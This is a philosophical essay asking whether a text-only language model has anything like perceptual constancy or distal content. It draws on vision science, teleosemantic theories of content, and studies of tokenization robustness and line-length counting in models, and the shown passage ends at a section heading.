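# Proximal Stimulus and Distal Cause for a Model Whose Only Input Is Text

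## Stable objects, changing stimulation and perceptual constancy

Perceptual constancy is the ability to perceive an object's size, shape, color or other attribute as stable while the stimulation of the sense organs changes. A door keeps looking rectangular to someone walking past it, although the outline it casts on the retina changes with every step. Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy* gives the example of a speaker's voice, which in an ordinary sense sounds equally loud from across the room and from a meter away, although very different amounts of energy reach the ear. Psychologists have studied such cases since the nineteenth century, and some philosophers hold that constancy is where an animal begins to represent a world beyond itself. It is an open question whether a language model whose only input is text has anything comparable to the changing stimulation or the stable object.

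The *proximal stimulus* is the physical or digital input reaching a system's receiving surface, such as the image on the retina or a sequence of symbols entering a computer program. The *distal object* is the thing, property or state of affairs beyond that surface that causes the proximal stimulus and that a perception may be about. When someone looks at a dinner plate, the plate is the distal object and a patch of focused light on the retina is the proximal stimulus. *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived* (Burge and Burge, 2022) reports a consensus in vision science that people perceive the plate and not the patch. The eye senses the patch, and the visual system uses it to form a perception of the plate.

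The terms "distal" and "proximal" come from Gestalt psychology and related work. In 1926 the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider distinguished things from the media, such as light, that carry their effects to an organism. Wolf (2003), in *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*, recounts that four years later Heider described four layers: distant things, the stimuli that strike the organism, the events inside it that lie close to those stimuli, and experiences directed at things. Heider thought that the outer and inner ends of this chain are closely connected, while any single event in between is replaceable. Hochberg, in *James Jerome Gibson*, credits Heider with introducing the two terms for stimulation. Heider (1939), in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories*, points in turn to Kurt Koffka's use of "proximal" and "distant" stimuli.

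Egon Brunswik, who knew Heider in Austria, centered a research program on distal objects. He wanted an inventory of the objects that an organism can reach, by perception or action, through widely varying stimuli and movements. Heider admired this but thought it incomplete, because an account of seeing the plate must also include the light. If the distant environment alone determined what an animal perceives, the animal could perceive without any stimulation of its senses, and nothing would explain why it perceives one distant object at a given moment and not another.

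### The same height at two distances

Size is the easiest attribute to put in numbers. The visual angle of an object is the angle it takes up at the eye, and for an object seen straight on it equals 2 × arctan(height ÷ (2 × distance)). A person 1.8 m tall who stands 5 m away takes up 2 × arctan(0.9 ÷ 5), or about 20.4 degrees. At 10 m the angle is about 10.3 degrees. The angle roughly halves and the image on the retina shrinks with it, yet the person looks the same height.

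The angle alone could not have produced that result, because a child 0.9 m tall at a distance of 5 m also takes up 10.3 degrees. To tell the adult from the child, a visual system also needs information about distance, since height equals 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2). The same 10.3 degrees gives a height of 1.8 m at 10 m and 0.9 m at 5 m. At short range, Cohen reports, the visual system can use how far the two eyes turn inward and small differences between their images. Farther away, it can compare the object with other things in view and use memory of how large a familiar thing is. At least at close range, this doesn't require much intellect, as Cohen cites evidence of size constancy in newborn babies and in goldfish.

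### One stimulus, many causes

Different distal objects can also produce the same proximal stimulus. The amount of light that a matte surface sends to the eye is, to a first approximation, the light falling on it multiplied by its reflectance, the fraction of light it reflects. A nearly white surface with a reflectance of 0.8 under a light of 100 units sends 80 units, and so does a gray surface with a reflectance of 0.4 under a light of 200 units. The amount of light reaching a receptor is therefore not enough to determine which surface reflected it.

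Psychologists call this an underdetermination problem, or an inverse problem, because the system must work back from an effect to its cause, and many causes fit. The ambiguity is severe for light. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, cite a 1948 experimental result according to which any given intensity of light can look like any shade from white to black if the surroundings change in the right way.

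Perceptual constancy depends on context and on assumptions that usually hold. Ganson and colleagues describe one such assumption from a theory of how people see shades of gray, which is that the surface sending the most light is white. Under a light of 100 units, surfaces of reflectance 0.4 and 0.8 placed side by side send 40 and 80 units. If the light doubles, they send 80 and 160. The ratio stays the same, so a system that treats the brighter surface as white and scales the other to it will assign the same two shades both times, which is constancy. But surfaces of reflectance 0.2 and 0.4 under a light of 200 units, with nothing else in view, also send 40 and 80, and the system will see the 0.4 surface as white when it is gray. The assumption that usually works causes this error, and psychologists use such assumptions to explain illusions as well as accurate perception.

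Most models of color constancy have the visual system estimate the lighting and then remove its contribution, leaving a description of the surface. Cohen describes a less familiar family of models that skip the last step. The system instead compares two signals and tests whether a change of lighting alone could account for the difference. A change from 40 and 80 to 80 and 160 passes because one stronger lamp would produce it, but a change from 40 and 80 to 40 and 160 fails unless the light is uneven. When a change passes, the system can treat the surfaces as the same without working out their reflectance. So a perceiver might re-identify a thing across changing conditions while representing less about it than its success would suggest.

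### Burge's criterion

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave constancy its largest role. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he defines constancies as capacities to represent a particular thing or attribute, in a systematic way, "as the same despite significant variations in registration of proximal stimulation". Green quotes this definition in *Structure Constancy* and points out that "as the same" has two readings. On the weaker reading, a perceiver who sees the person at 5 m and again at 10 m need only attribute the same height both times. On the stronger reading, the perceiver must also represent that the height is the same, which requires an ability to represent a comparison or relation between the two heights.

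The word "registration" in the definition is important to Burge's theory. A state *registers* information about a stimulus when it reliably carries that information without yet representing anything as being so. *Tradução do original "Origins of Perception"* (Burge, 2026), the Portuguese translation of an essay based on a 2009 lecture, explains registration by statistical correlation, often with the added requirements that the stimulus cause the state and that the correlation serve a biological function. A plant's sensitivity to light meets this standard, as do a paramecium's sensitivity to chemicals and even a water pump's sensitivity to the level of the liquid. Burge accepts that people may call all of this "representation", but argues that the word then adds nothing to an explanation already complete in terms of correlation, cause and function.

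In Burge's stricter sense of representation, perceptual states can by their nature be accurate or inaccurate. Vision science explains how they come to be accurate and when they are illusory. A plant could also be described as right or wrong about the sun, but this would explain nothing further about the plant, just as describing a planet's present motion as an accurate representation of its orbit would add nothing to astronomy.

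Burge thinks biological function cannot supply the missing notion of accuracy, because success in a biological function is a practical matter of survival, and in principle an animal could do well even if all its states were inaccurate. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, he says the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done".

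In practice, constancy separates the two kinds of state. Suppose a state inside an animal depends only on the amount of light reaching its eye. It rises from 80 to 160 when the lamp doubles in brightness, and it stays at 80 when a gray surface in strong light replaces a white one in weak light. We can explain this state fully without mentioning surfaces. Now suppose another state stays the same for the white surface when the lamp doubles, but in ordinary scenes differs between the white and gray surfaces even when both send 80 units of light to the eye. This pattern matches the surface's reflectance, not the amount of light coming from it. It is then natural to explain the state by saying that the animal's visual system attributes a shade to the surface, and to ask under what conditions it gets the shade right.

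Burge calls the step from the local stimulus to the environment *objectification*. He holds that constancies are both necessary and sufficient for it in perception, so they mark the point where objective representation starts. To represent objectively in this sense, an animal has to represent things in its surroundings, and the constancies show that it does. It needs no concept of a mind-independent world and no ability to reflect on its own point of view. Ganson and colleagues, who reject the link between constancy and representation, report that Burge does not count human smell as perception because it registers chemicals at the nostrils and has no constancies. Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, wants to redefine constancy as the tracking of stable relations within a scene or between the scene and the perceiver, arguing that guiding action often does not require recovering an object's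 own properties.

### Why constancy is more than the same response

Perceptual constancy requires more than *invariance*, which is giving the same response to different inputs. A smoke alarm makes the same noise for burnt toast, a cigarette and a house fire. A bathroom scale with a jammed needle is as invariant as any device could be, since it shows the same weight for everyone who steps on it. Knowing that a response is invariant doesn't tell us why it stays the same or what, if anything, it tracks.

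The formula also fails in the other direction. Cohen's example is a plain ceramic cup, half in shadow. It looks one color all over, which makes it a standard case of color constancy. But viewers can easily see where the shadow begins, which they couldn't do if they responded to both halves in exactly the same way. The penny that looks round from an angle also looks tilted. Cohen argues that if constancy required an unchanging response, none of the textbook examples would qualify.

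In a 1986 experiment that Cohen describes, Arend and Reeves showed people a colored patch under one light and asked them to adjust it until it matched a standard patch under another. When asked to match hue and saturation, people made large adjustments, as though the two patches had looked quite different. When asked to make the patch look as if it came from the same piece of paper as the standard, the same people made very small adjustments. They could perceive both the difference and the sameness, and the instruction determined which one they used.

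Burge and Burge explain how a viewer can see an object's size and shape as constant and still notice a change. An object's distance from the viewer and its tilt are facts about the environment, though they involve the viewer, and vision represents them alongside size and shape. Someone who watches a friend walk from 5 m to 10 m away sees one height and two distances. The observer can notice the change without perceiving the shrunken retinal image.

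Constancy therefore requires more than invariance. The response has to stay stable when only the stimulus changes, but change when the object does. The case for constancy is stronger if the system also retains information about what changed, such as the distance or the lighting. Cohen concedes that nobody has a fully general account of which similarities in response, across which changes of condition, amount to constancy. Some cases are clear, but the rest are open to argument.

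### A model that receives only text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Its *context* is the sequence of tokens it is currently processing, including its own earlier output. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which mix in information from earlier tokens. The patterns of numbers these layers produce are its *activations*. The model uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program then picks one and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. In post-training, people rate the model's answers or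 an automatic check scores them, for instance by running code to see whether it works, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely.

Many leading models now take images as well as text, so a model confined to text is a special case. One example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. It learned from text, and it reads and writes only text. A model with image input has something like a retinal image to start from, and the terms "proximal" and "distal" apply to it fairly easily. They are harder to apply to a model that receives only text. Its input tokens vary a great deal, but it is not obvious what lies at the far end of the causal chain that produced them.

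Suppose a tenant pastes a landlord's letter about a broken boiler into a chat with such a model and asks what to do. The boiler (part of the world the text describes), the landlord (the author) and the tenant (the conversation partner) all helped to cause the tokens that reached the model. Each could stay the same while the words changed. For example, another letter could describe the same boiler, the landlord could write about the rent, or the tenant could phrase the question differently. The world described, the author and the conversation partner are therefore three candidates for the distal object. For each, it is an open question whether a text-only model tracks the thing itself through such changes, as a perceiver tracks a person's height, or merely gives the same response to different strings of words.

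## What plays the part of stimulation when the only input is text

When the tenant pastes the landlord's letter into a chat, it starts as a string of characters, which a program called a tokenizer converts into tokens. The model then turns each token into its list of numbers, called a *vector*, and processes the vectors for the whole context together. One could reasonably call the string, the tokens, the vectors or the whole context the proximal stimulus. The choice matters for constancy because it determines what counts as a change in stimulation.

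### Characters, tokens, vectors and context

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the method most tokenizers use. A program starts with a large body of text split into bytes, each of which is a single character in plain English. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbors into a new token and repeats this until the vocabulary is big enough. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always yields the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

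The vocabulary still contains the small pieces, however, so there are other ways to split the same text. The tokenizer would normally make "_cat", where the underscore stands for a space, into one token, [_cat], but the three tokens [_], [c] and [at] spell the same thing. If the vocabulary numbered the whole word 4719 and the three pieces 220, 66 and 266, the model would receive either 4719 or 220, 66, 266, two inputs with no number in common. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are up to 2^(n−1) ways to split the string. That makes up to 8 ways for "_cat" and up to 512 for a string of ten characters.

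Tokens are a better choice for the stimulus than the string, since the model never receives characters. The two versions of "_cat" are then two stimuli with the same string behind them. If the string were the stimulus, they would be one stimulus, and it would be unremarkable for a model to treat them alike. Tokens can still be the stimulus even if the tokenizer is part of the system, as the lens is part of the eye. The lens focuses light before it reaches the receptors, yet the usual example of a proximal stimulus is the image on the retina.

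Coelho Mollo and Millière stress in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models process tokens as vectors and do not manipulate symbols in the traditional sense. But an ordinary model first looks up one fixed vector for each token, so these vectors change exactly when the tokens do and add little to a description of the input. Once the layers start to change the vectors, they are part of the system's response. Models can also work without fixed vectors. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes models in which a symbol has no stable representation from one sequence to the next, and which can still infer what symbols mean from patterns within the context.

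A single token, like the light at a single receptor, is too small to be the stimulus because too many causes could have produced it. The token for "it" in the landlord's letter could refer to the boiler or the rent, and the surrounding words help to settle which. So the best candidate is the sequence of tokens in the whole context. Many differences then count as variation in the stimulus, including a different split of one word into tokens, a synonym, a reordered paragraph or an extra greeting at the top.

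### Training text and the context at the moment of use

Training text shapes a model's internal settings, called *weights*, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context affects the model during use without changing the weights. Human vision has a similar division. The assumption that the brightest surface is white is a standing feature of the visual system, while the light now reaching the eye is the stimulus. By that comparison, the context is the proximal stimulus, and the training text is part of the history that built the system.

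The training text and the text in the model's context can have different causes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) traces the relevant activations in the model back to text about cats, and that text back to cats. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, makes a similar point about the name "Obama", whose use in language goes back partly to Obama himself. But the boiler in the tenant's letter presumably appears in no training text. The model learned about boilers from other boilers, through manuals and complaints, and anything it tracks about this one has to come through the letter. Conversely, a model can produce a paragraph about Obama when nothing in its context came from him, which looks more like memory than perception.

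Part of the context also comes from the model itself. If a 100-word question gets a 200-word answer, about two thirds of the context ends up being the model's own output. Animals face something similar when they hear their own voices or move their eyes. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied a case where the model has to track its own output. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a set length, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Below 11 words the length was almost always exact, and at 24 words the median error was under four words. They found three attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) whose combined output grew as the sentence approached its target length. A stable quantity inside a model may therefore concern nothing outside the model except the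 text it has just produced.

### The same string in unfamiliar tokens

If tokens are the stimulus, the simplest test of stability is to change the tokens while keeping the string the same. Zheng and colleagues did this with three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, which included school science, general knowledge and mathematics. They split the text either at random into finer pieces than usual or into one token per character, then measured how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

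| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages are high for input unlike anything in training, but they include some large drops. On an easy set of science questions, OLMo's score fell from 85.4 to 36.4 when it received the text as single characters.

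What stays stable is less clear. In a follow-up test on the Llama-3.1-8B family, the model had to repeat an oddly split word, correcting any typos. The version trained to follow instructions scored 92.0%, and the base version, trained only to predict text, scored 90.8%. But when the researchers paired an oddly split word with a misspelled one and asked which was misspelled, the two versions scored 55.8% and 48.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The model could recover the word without being able to tell an unusual split from a typo.

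Someone looking at a half-shaded cup sees one color and also sees the shadow. These models recover the word "cat" when it is misspelled or oddly split into tokens, but they in effect treat the odd split as a misspelling, like mistaking the shadow for a stain. Only the misspelling changes the string, so a system that tracked the string should tell the two apart. The models seem to track the word here.

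Other results from Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the model does not fully recover the string, since its accuracy depends on how the string is split into tokens. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When the researchers grouped them from the right, as 1, 000 and 000, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when each letter was its own token.

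The stability of the answers also depends a lot on the second stage of training, which uses instructions and responses. Given single-character input, base models produced near-nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear", apparently continuing what they treated as misspellings in the prompt. Models that had gone through the second stage answered fluently. In an experiment with a small Llama model, this worked only if the training format marked off the instruction from the response. Without those markers, the share of output words on a list of common English words fell from about 79% to 7%. So a fluent answer is weak evidence that the model has recognized the words behind the odd tokens, since it may have learned to write well whatever the prompt looks like.

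Tests in English may also make models look more robust to changes in tokenization than they are. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define tokenization invariance as giving approximately the same output for any two token sequences that decode to the same string. They tested it in 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, scores fell by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. They fell most in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many small pieces. Further training on varied splits helped, and training on English alone improved scores in other languages as well, so models can learn something fairly general about splits, though they don't reliably learn it from ordinary training.

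### Keeping count of a line

A second test at this level concerns line width, which no single token encodes. Much text on the internet has lines of limited width, and predicting it well requires predicting where each line ends. A person can see the margin, but a model receives only token numbers, without character counts.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model was predicting the breaks with high probability. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, which leaves eight. The next word could be "tin", which fits, or "aluminum", which doesn't because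 it needs ten characters with its space and full stop.

At the start, each token's vector carries information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers then estimate the length of the line so far. They roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average of four characters, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Other heads compare this estimate with the length of earlier lines to find the space remaining. Late layers combine the remaining space with information about the likely next word to raise or lower the probability of a line break.

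The researchers could read the count off the model's activations with a *probe*, a simple classifier or formula fitted to them. The probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in line length, although a finer set of probes was typically off by about five characters. A probe alone doesn't show that the model uses the count, so the researchers also replaced the activation pattern for 42 characters with the average pattern for other counts, and the prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Deleting the part of the activations that carried the count seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

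The researchers also found a way to disrupt the model's count. In files that record changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark a place where a line count might sensibly restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose about aluminum, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@", and the model stopped predicting the break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. They call the "@@" effect a visual illusion, but say they aren't claiming a direct analogy with human illusions. It does have the same structure as the gray surface that looks white, because in both cases an assumption that usually works fails.

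Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar count in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and deleting it sharply increased the errors. This model missed the correct width by 13.5 characters on average, but by 32.9 when the context held only one to three example lines. The two timescales here are training, which supplied the ability to count, and the context, which supplied the width.

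Given these results, the general claim in the title of Lee and Lim's (2024) *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* is too strong. They tested models on visual and auditory properties of language and found that some of the strongest models of the time scored near the 50% expected from guessing. The results may differ because tracking line length helps a model predict ordinary text, while whatever those tests required helps much less.

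The string and the line length are better described as less proximal features of the text, because neither is distal in the sense that a boiler is. The string does come before the tokens, since somebody typed it, but anyone with the tokens and the vocabulary can recover it exactly and count the characters in the line. No comparable table converts a visual angle into a person's height.

The width limit is a more interesting case because somebody chose it and the text doesn't fully determine it. In the aluminum example, the first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53. The limit could be anything from 49 to 52, and the second line doesn't narrow the range. At 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would fit. A model that estimated the limit would be inferring a cause just outside the text from its effect. But Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model combines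 the earlier lines, so their evidence doesn't show that it estimates the limit.

Calling the line count a representation doesn't settle whether it concerns anything beyond the text. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behavior. The line count has a good claim to meet all four conditions, but Yetman explicitly allows the feature to belong to the system's own input.

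### Can text be a source of perceptual signal?

Yetman has a separate argument that text can do for a model some of what light does for an eye. Its target is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990: how can the symbols in a computer mean anything if the computer defines them only by other symbols? Many people have concluded that a text-only system can't have meaningful representations of the world, because it can't perceive the world. Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, replies by looking at where perception starts. Its earliest stages involve receptivity to some source of signal, such as light waves, pressure waves or airborne chemicals. The argument then has two premises:

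1. Text written by humans carries enough information about the world to be a possible source of perceptual signal for a suitably receptive agent.
2. Recent large language models are such agents.

Yetman concludes that a system can ground its symbols without images or sound. The conclusion has a stated limit, which is that the premises do not entail that language models are perceivers. (The philosopher Ruth Millikan makes a bolder claim about people, that they perceive the world through language.)

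The first premise depends on what "enough" means. Yetman's paper on representation measures information as a reduction in uncertainty, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is what remains once Y is known. Suppose the boiler is equally likely to be working or broken, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its condition. If the landlord's letter always reports that condition correctly, it carries one bit. If the letter is right 90% of the time, whether the boiler is working or broken, it carries about 0.53 bits. If the landlord would write the same letter regardless, it carries none. So text can carry vast amounts of information about the world. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) offers some support, reporting that words like "see" and "hear" in the prompt can shift a text-only model's representations toward those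 of models trained on images or sound. But almost anything carries some information about almost anything else, and a signal must do more than carry information to be perceptual.

The second premise requires models to be receptive in the right way, which for Yetman's conclusion means being sensitive to the world through the text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "perception" is an apt word for what early layers do, but their line-counting results show rich sensitivity only to features of the text itself, which is easier to establish.

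Chalmers starts from the definition of a sense. Typical senses involve input from outside, a certain kind of rich experience, and analog representation, meaning roughly that the representation varies continuously with what it represents, as a picture does. But any of these can be missing. Unconscious perception lacks the experience, for example, and digital sensors need not represent anything in analog form. Chalmers adopts a working definition that requires only one of the three, and text input counts as a sense on this definition. It arguably wouldn't if a sense required experience or analog representation. Chalmers goes on to reject the view that thought requires sensing, and chose a generous definition to be fair to that view, so the result shouldn't be taken as a discovery that models sense.

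An obvious objection is that reading a code is not sensing. Someone who reads a gas meter learns how much gas the house has used but doesn't perceive the gas. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares language to a codebook and argues that text contains the labels of the entries and the relations among them, but not their content. A model could learn from text that red is closer to orange than to blue and still lack whatever seeing red provides. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that people are causally coupled to the world through perception, whereas any grounding a model has is "human-delivered". The essay *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) holds that models recombine text written by grounded humans "without any grounding whatsoever".

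This objection is strong against anyone who claims that models perceive, but Yetman doesn't claim that. It bears on the first premise only if a perceptual signal has to reach the system without passing through another mind and a set of conventions. Yetman's argument seems to need only enough information and a receiver able to use it. I think the disagreement is mostly about whether the signal has to arrive that way, and more experiments on language models won't settle it.

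The objection is also harder to apply to some text than to the landlord's letter. Chalmers imagines writing out an image file as text and giving it to a text-only model. Image files are already digital, so this model and one that takes images would both be processing long sequences of binary numbers. Chalmers considers three answers: neither model has sensory representations, both can, or only the image model does, because images and text play different roles inside the two systems. Chalmers tentatively favors the second. A camera produced the numbers and nobody described the scene, so the objection that a human had to deliver the information is much weaker here. It still applies to prose that somebody composed, which is nearly everything a text-only model receives.

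## When an internal state is about a distant cause and not the text

Suppose a cow in a field causes a cow-shaped pattern on someone's retina, and the pattern causes a state in that person's brain. We would ordinarily say that the state is about the cow. The *distality problem* is to explain why it is about the cow rather than the retinal pattern, which is a closer cause. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* introduces the problem through the crude causal theory, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's name for the view that a type of state is about whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause the state, but so do cow-shaped retinal patterns, and the theory provides no basis for choosing the cow. Nobody accepts the crude theory, but accepted theories face the same problem.

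The causal chain is longer for a text-only model. When a tenant's boiler breaks down, the landlord comes to believe it has and writes a sentence saying so. A tokenizer turns the sentence into tokens, and the tokens cause an activation in the model. If an activation reliably occurs when someone pastes in a report of a broken boiler, it could be about the boiler, the landlord's belief, the sentence or the tokens, since all of them help to cause it.

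### Correlation favors the nearest cause

On some theories, an internal state is about whatever it statistically depends on most strongly. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that such theories tend to pick a cause that is too close to the state.

Suppose a model reads a landlord's letter about whether a boiler works. The landlord is right 90% of the time, the letter reports the landlord's belief correctly 90% of the time, and the model's internal state matches the letter 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the state matches the landlord's belief in about 89% of cases and the boiler's actual condition in about 81%. Each link adds errors, so the state will normally correlate best with the text.

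Artiga and Sebastián also object that frequencies can't fix what a state is about, because a state can be mistaken more often than not. Some harmless flies look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. If there are six such flies for every four bees, and predators react equally to the two, then most of a predator's alarms are caused by flies. Yet the alarm is presumably about bees, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why the predator passes up a harmless meal. If frequencies fixed what a state is about, killing some bees could change what the alarm is about. On that view, enough false letters could also change what a model's state is about, even if the model itself stayed the same.

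They suggest appealing to *function*. A state may have the function of representing something distant even if it correlates better with something near. They admit that this needs much more detail, which several philosophers have tried to supply.

### Neander, Dretske and Schulte

When a worm crawls past a toad, a group of cells in the toad's midbrain becomes active. In Karen Neander's theory, this activity is about whatever the toad's visual system has the function of responding to, and the system has that function because responding in this way helped the toad's ancestors survive. But the toad responds to worms by responding to patterns of light. According to Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Neander accepts that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another has both functions. So function alone doesn't determine whether the activity is about the worm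 or the light.

Neander chooses between them by an asymmetry of information. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm doesn't carry information about the retinal pattern, so the state is about the worm. In the letter example, the tokens carry information about the boiler, but the boiler doesn't carry information about the tokens, because it can break without anyone writing about it. The state would therefore be about the boiler, provided that responding to boilers is one of the model's functions. The rule can't decide between the string and its tokens, because in ordinary use each determines the other.

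It's also unclear how far back in the causal chain the content should lie. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that Neander's theory fails to solve the distality problem, and Garson describes one of Schulte's examples. In it, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to catch the insect only when it is red. The redness carries information about the potassium, so under Neander's rule the toad's perceptual state is about potassium, which toads can't see. Neander had wanted perceptual states to be about visible surface properties. By the same rule, the model's state when it reads the letter would be about a cracked valve deep inside the boiler if training had rewarded advice that led people to replace such valves.

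Fred Dretske's 1986 proposal requires several routes to the same state. Dretske concedes that if a bacterium has only a single internal magnet for finding north, we have no principled way to say what its state is about. But suppose a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, and either produces the same state. On Dretske's proposal, the state is about the snake, because both routes start with the snake and the state can occur without the sight or without the sound.

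Dretske answers the objection that the state is about a disjunction (this visual pattern or that sound) by pointing out that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat learns to recognize snakes by smell, the list of triggers grows. It can keep growing, so no finite list gives the state's content over time. Garson prefers to put this in terms of function, saying that the mechanism's job in the species is to respond to whatever signs the rat happens to learn, rather than to a particular list of stimuli.

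If a language model enters the same internal state when it reads "the boiler has packed in", "there's no hot water again" or the same complaint in Polish, that state is not about any one sequence of tokens. But if the complaints all come from the landlord's letters, the state could be about the boiler or about what the landlord believes, and more wordings from the same writer can't settle which. Reports that don't depend on the landlord's beliefs are more informative, such as an engineer's invoice or an error log from the boiler's control unit. The log is especially useful because the unit can produce it without anyone having a belief about the boiler.

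Models can apparently learn new signs as well. If a tenant says that "the dragon is asleep" will mean that the boiler is off, a capable model will treat the phrase that way for the rest of the chat. The model learns this from more text and never from a boiler, but the rat also relies on signs it already has when it learns the smell. The difference is that a snake usually caused those older signs, whereas the tenant can define the phrase even if the building has no boiler.

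Schulte keeps Neander's framework and adds three conditions on perceptual states. The most important is constancy, Burge's mark of objective representation. The toad's cells respond in the same way to an object 1 cm tall whether it is near or far, so the object is a *normal cause* of the response, meaning a cause of the kind at work when natural selection favored the system, and no single retinal pattern is. To exclude long lists of retinal patterns, Schulte adds that a state is about the most natural of its normal causes, roughly the least disjunctive one. If several causes are equally natural, the state is about the most immediate of them, which for the toad and the insect is the redness and not the potassium.

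### Objections to Schulte's conditions

Garson objects to each of the conditions. Schulte argues for constancy on the grounds that many different stimuli lead to one state, but Dretske uses the same argument for a broader requirement, and Schulte gives no reason for the restriction. Constancy mechanisms, as Garson understands them, work within a single sense such as vision, while Dretske's routes may run through several. Garson finds the condition about disjunctions ad hoc because it rules out the unwanted answer by stipulation, whereas Dretske points to a fact about how some animals learn. Garson also denies that the insect example raises the distality problem. Redness and potassium are two properties of one insect, and everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect. The dispute is over which property the state attributes to it.

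Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative has two fundamental problems, one empirical and one about changing response functions. The second might be that an animal acquires a new function whenever it learns a new sign, so its state would still have a definite list of triggers at any given moment. Schulte's theory covers only sensory perception, which is a fair reason for a narrower requirement. But it is doubtful that a text-only model's input counts as sensory, so Dretske's broader version is easier to apply to such a model.

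Balthazar's objection comes from the science of color. Suppose again that a visual system treats the brightest surface in view as white. When the lamp dims, a white surface beside a gray one still looks white, although less light reaches the eye from both. But the light from the white surface is still the brightest reaching the eye. This relative brightness was present every time the system correctly saw white, so it qualifies as a normal cause just as the surface's color does, and it is the more immediate of the two.

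Schulte could answer that a surface's color is more natural than a relation between patches of light. Balthazar doubts this because the causes of color are also relational. An electron in the surface absorbs light of a given energy only if a vacant orbital is higher in energy than its own by exactly that amount. One could instead appeal to the surface's overall disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, but many unrelated physical structures produce the same disposition, so the disposition looks disjunctive.

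Balthazar adds that constancy must have operated during selection. If the animal's ancestors had lived under one unchanging light, a single type of stimulus would have been present every time, and it would count as a normal cause. Training text has a similar limitation. A famous fact appears in thousands of wordings, but an obscure one may appear only in a single sentence that other pages copy, so nothing in training separates the fact from the sentence.

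### What the immediacy condition selects for text

Extending Schulte's conditions from perception to a language model is speculative. If they do apply, a state that stays the same across many wordings would not have any particular sequence of tokens as its content. The remaining candidates are the letter's report, the landlord's belief and the boiler. The report is the most immediate, so the state would be about a report of a broken boiler, much as the toad's state is about redness.

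Someone might object that countless sentences say that the boiler is broken and have no common form, so the property of saying so is itself disjunctive. In that case the internal state is about the next cause back, the landlord's belief, which is still closer to the model than the boiler is. The state is about the boiler only if neither that property nor the landlord's belief is a normal cause of it, for instance because the reports come from several people and an error log.

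Garson's complaint about the insect doesn't apply here, because a letter and a boiler are two things, not two properties of one thing, so choosing between them is a genuine distality problem. Dropping the immediacy condition wouldn't solve it, since that would leave the letter, the belief and the boiler all as candidates.

Balthazar's objection also applies to text. Sentences about broken boilers tend to occur near words such as "engineer", "cold" and "repair". A state could track this pattern, which lies entirely within text, through any number of rewordings, just as a visual system could track the brightest patch through changes in the light.

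### Letting the history of selection decide

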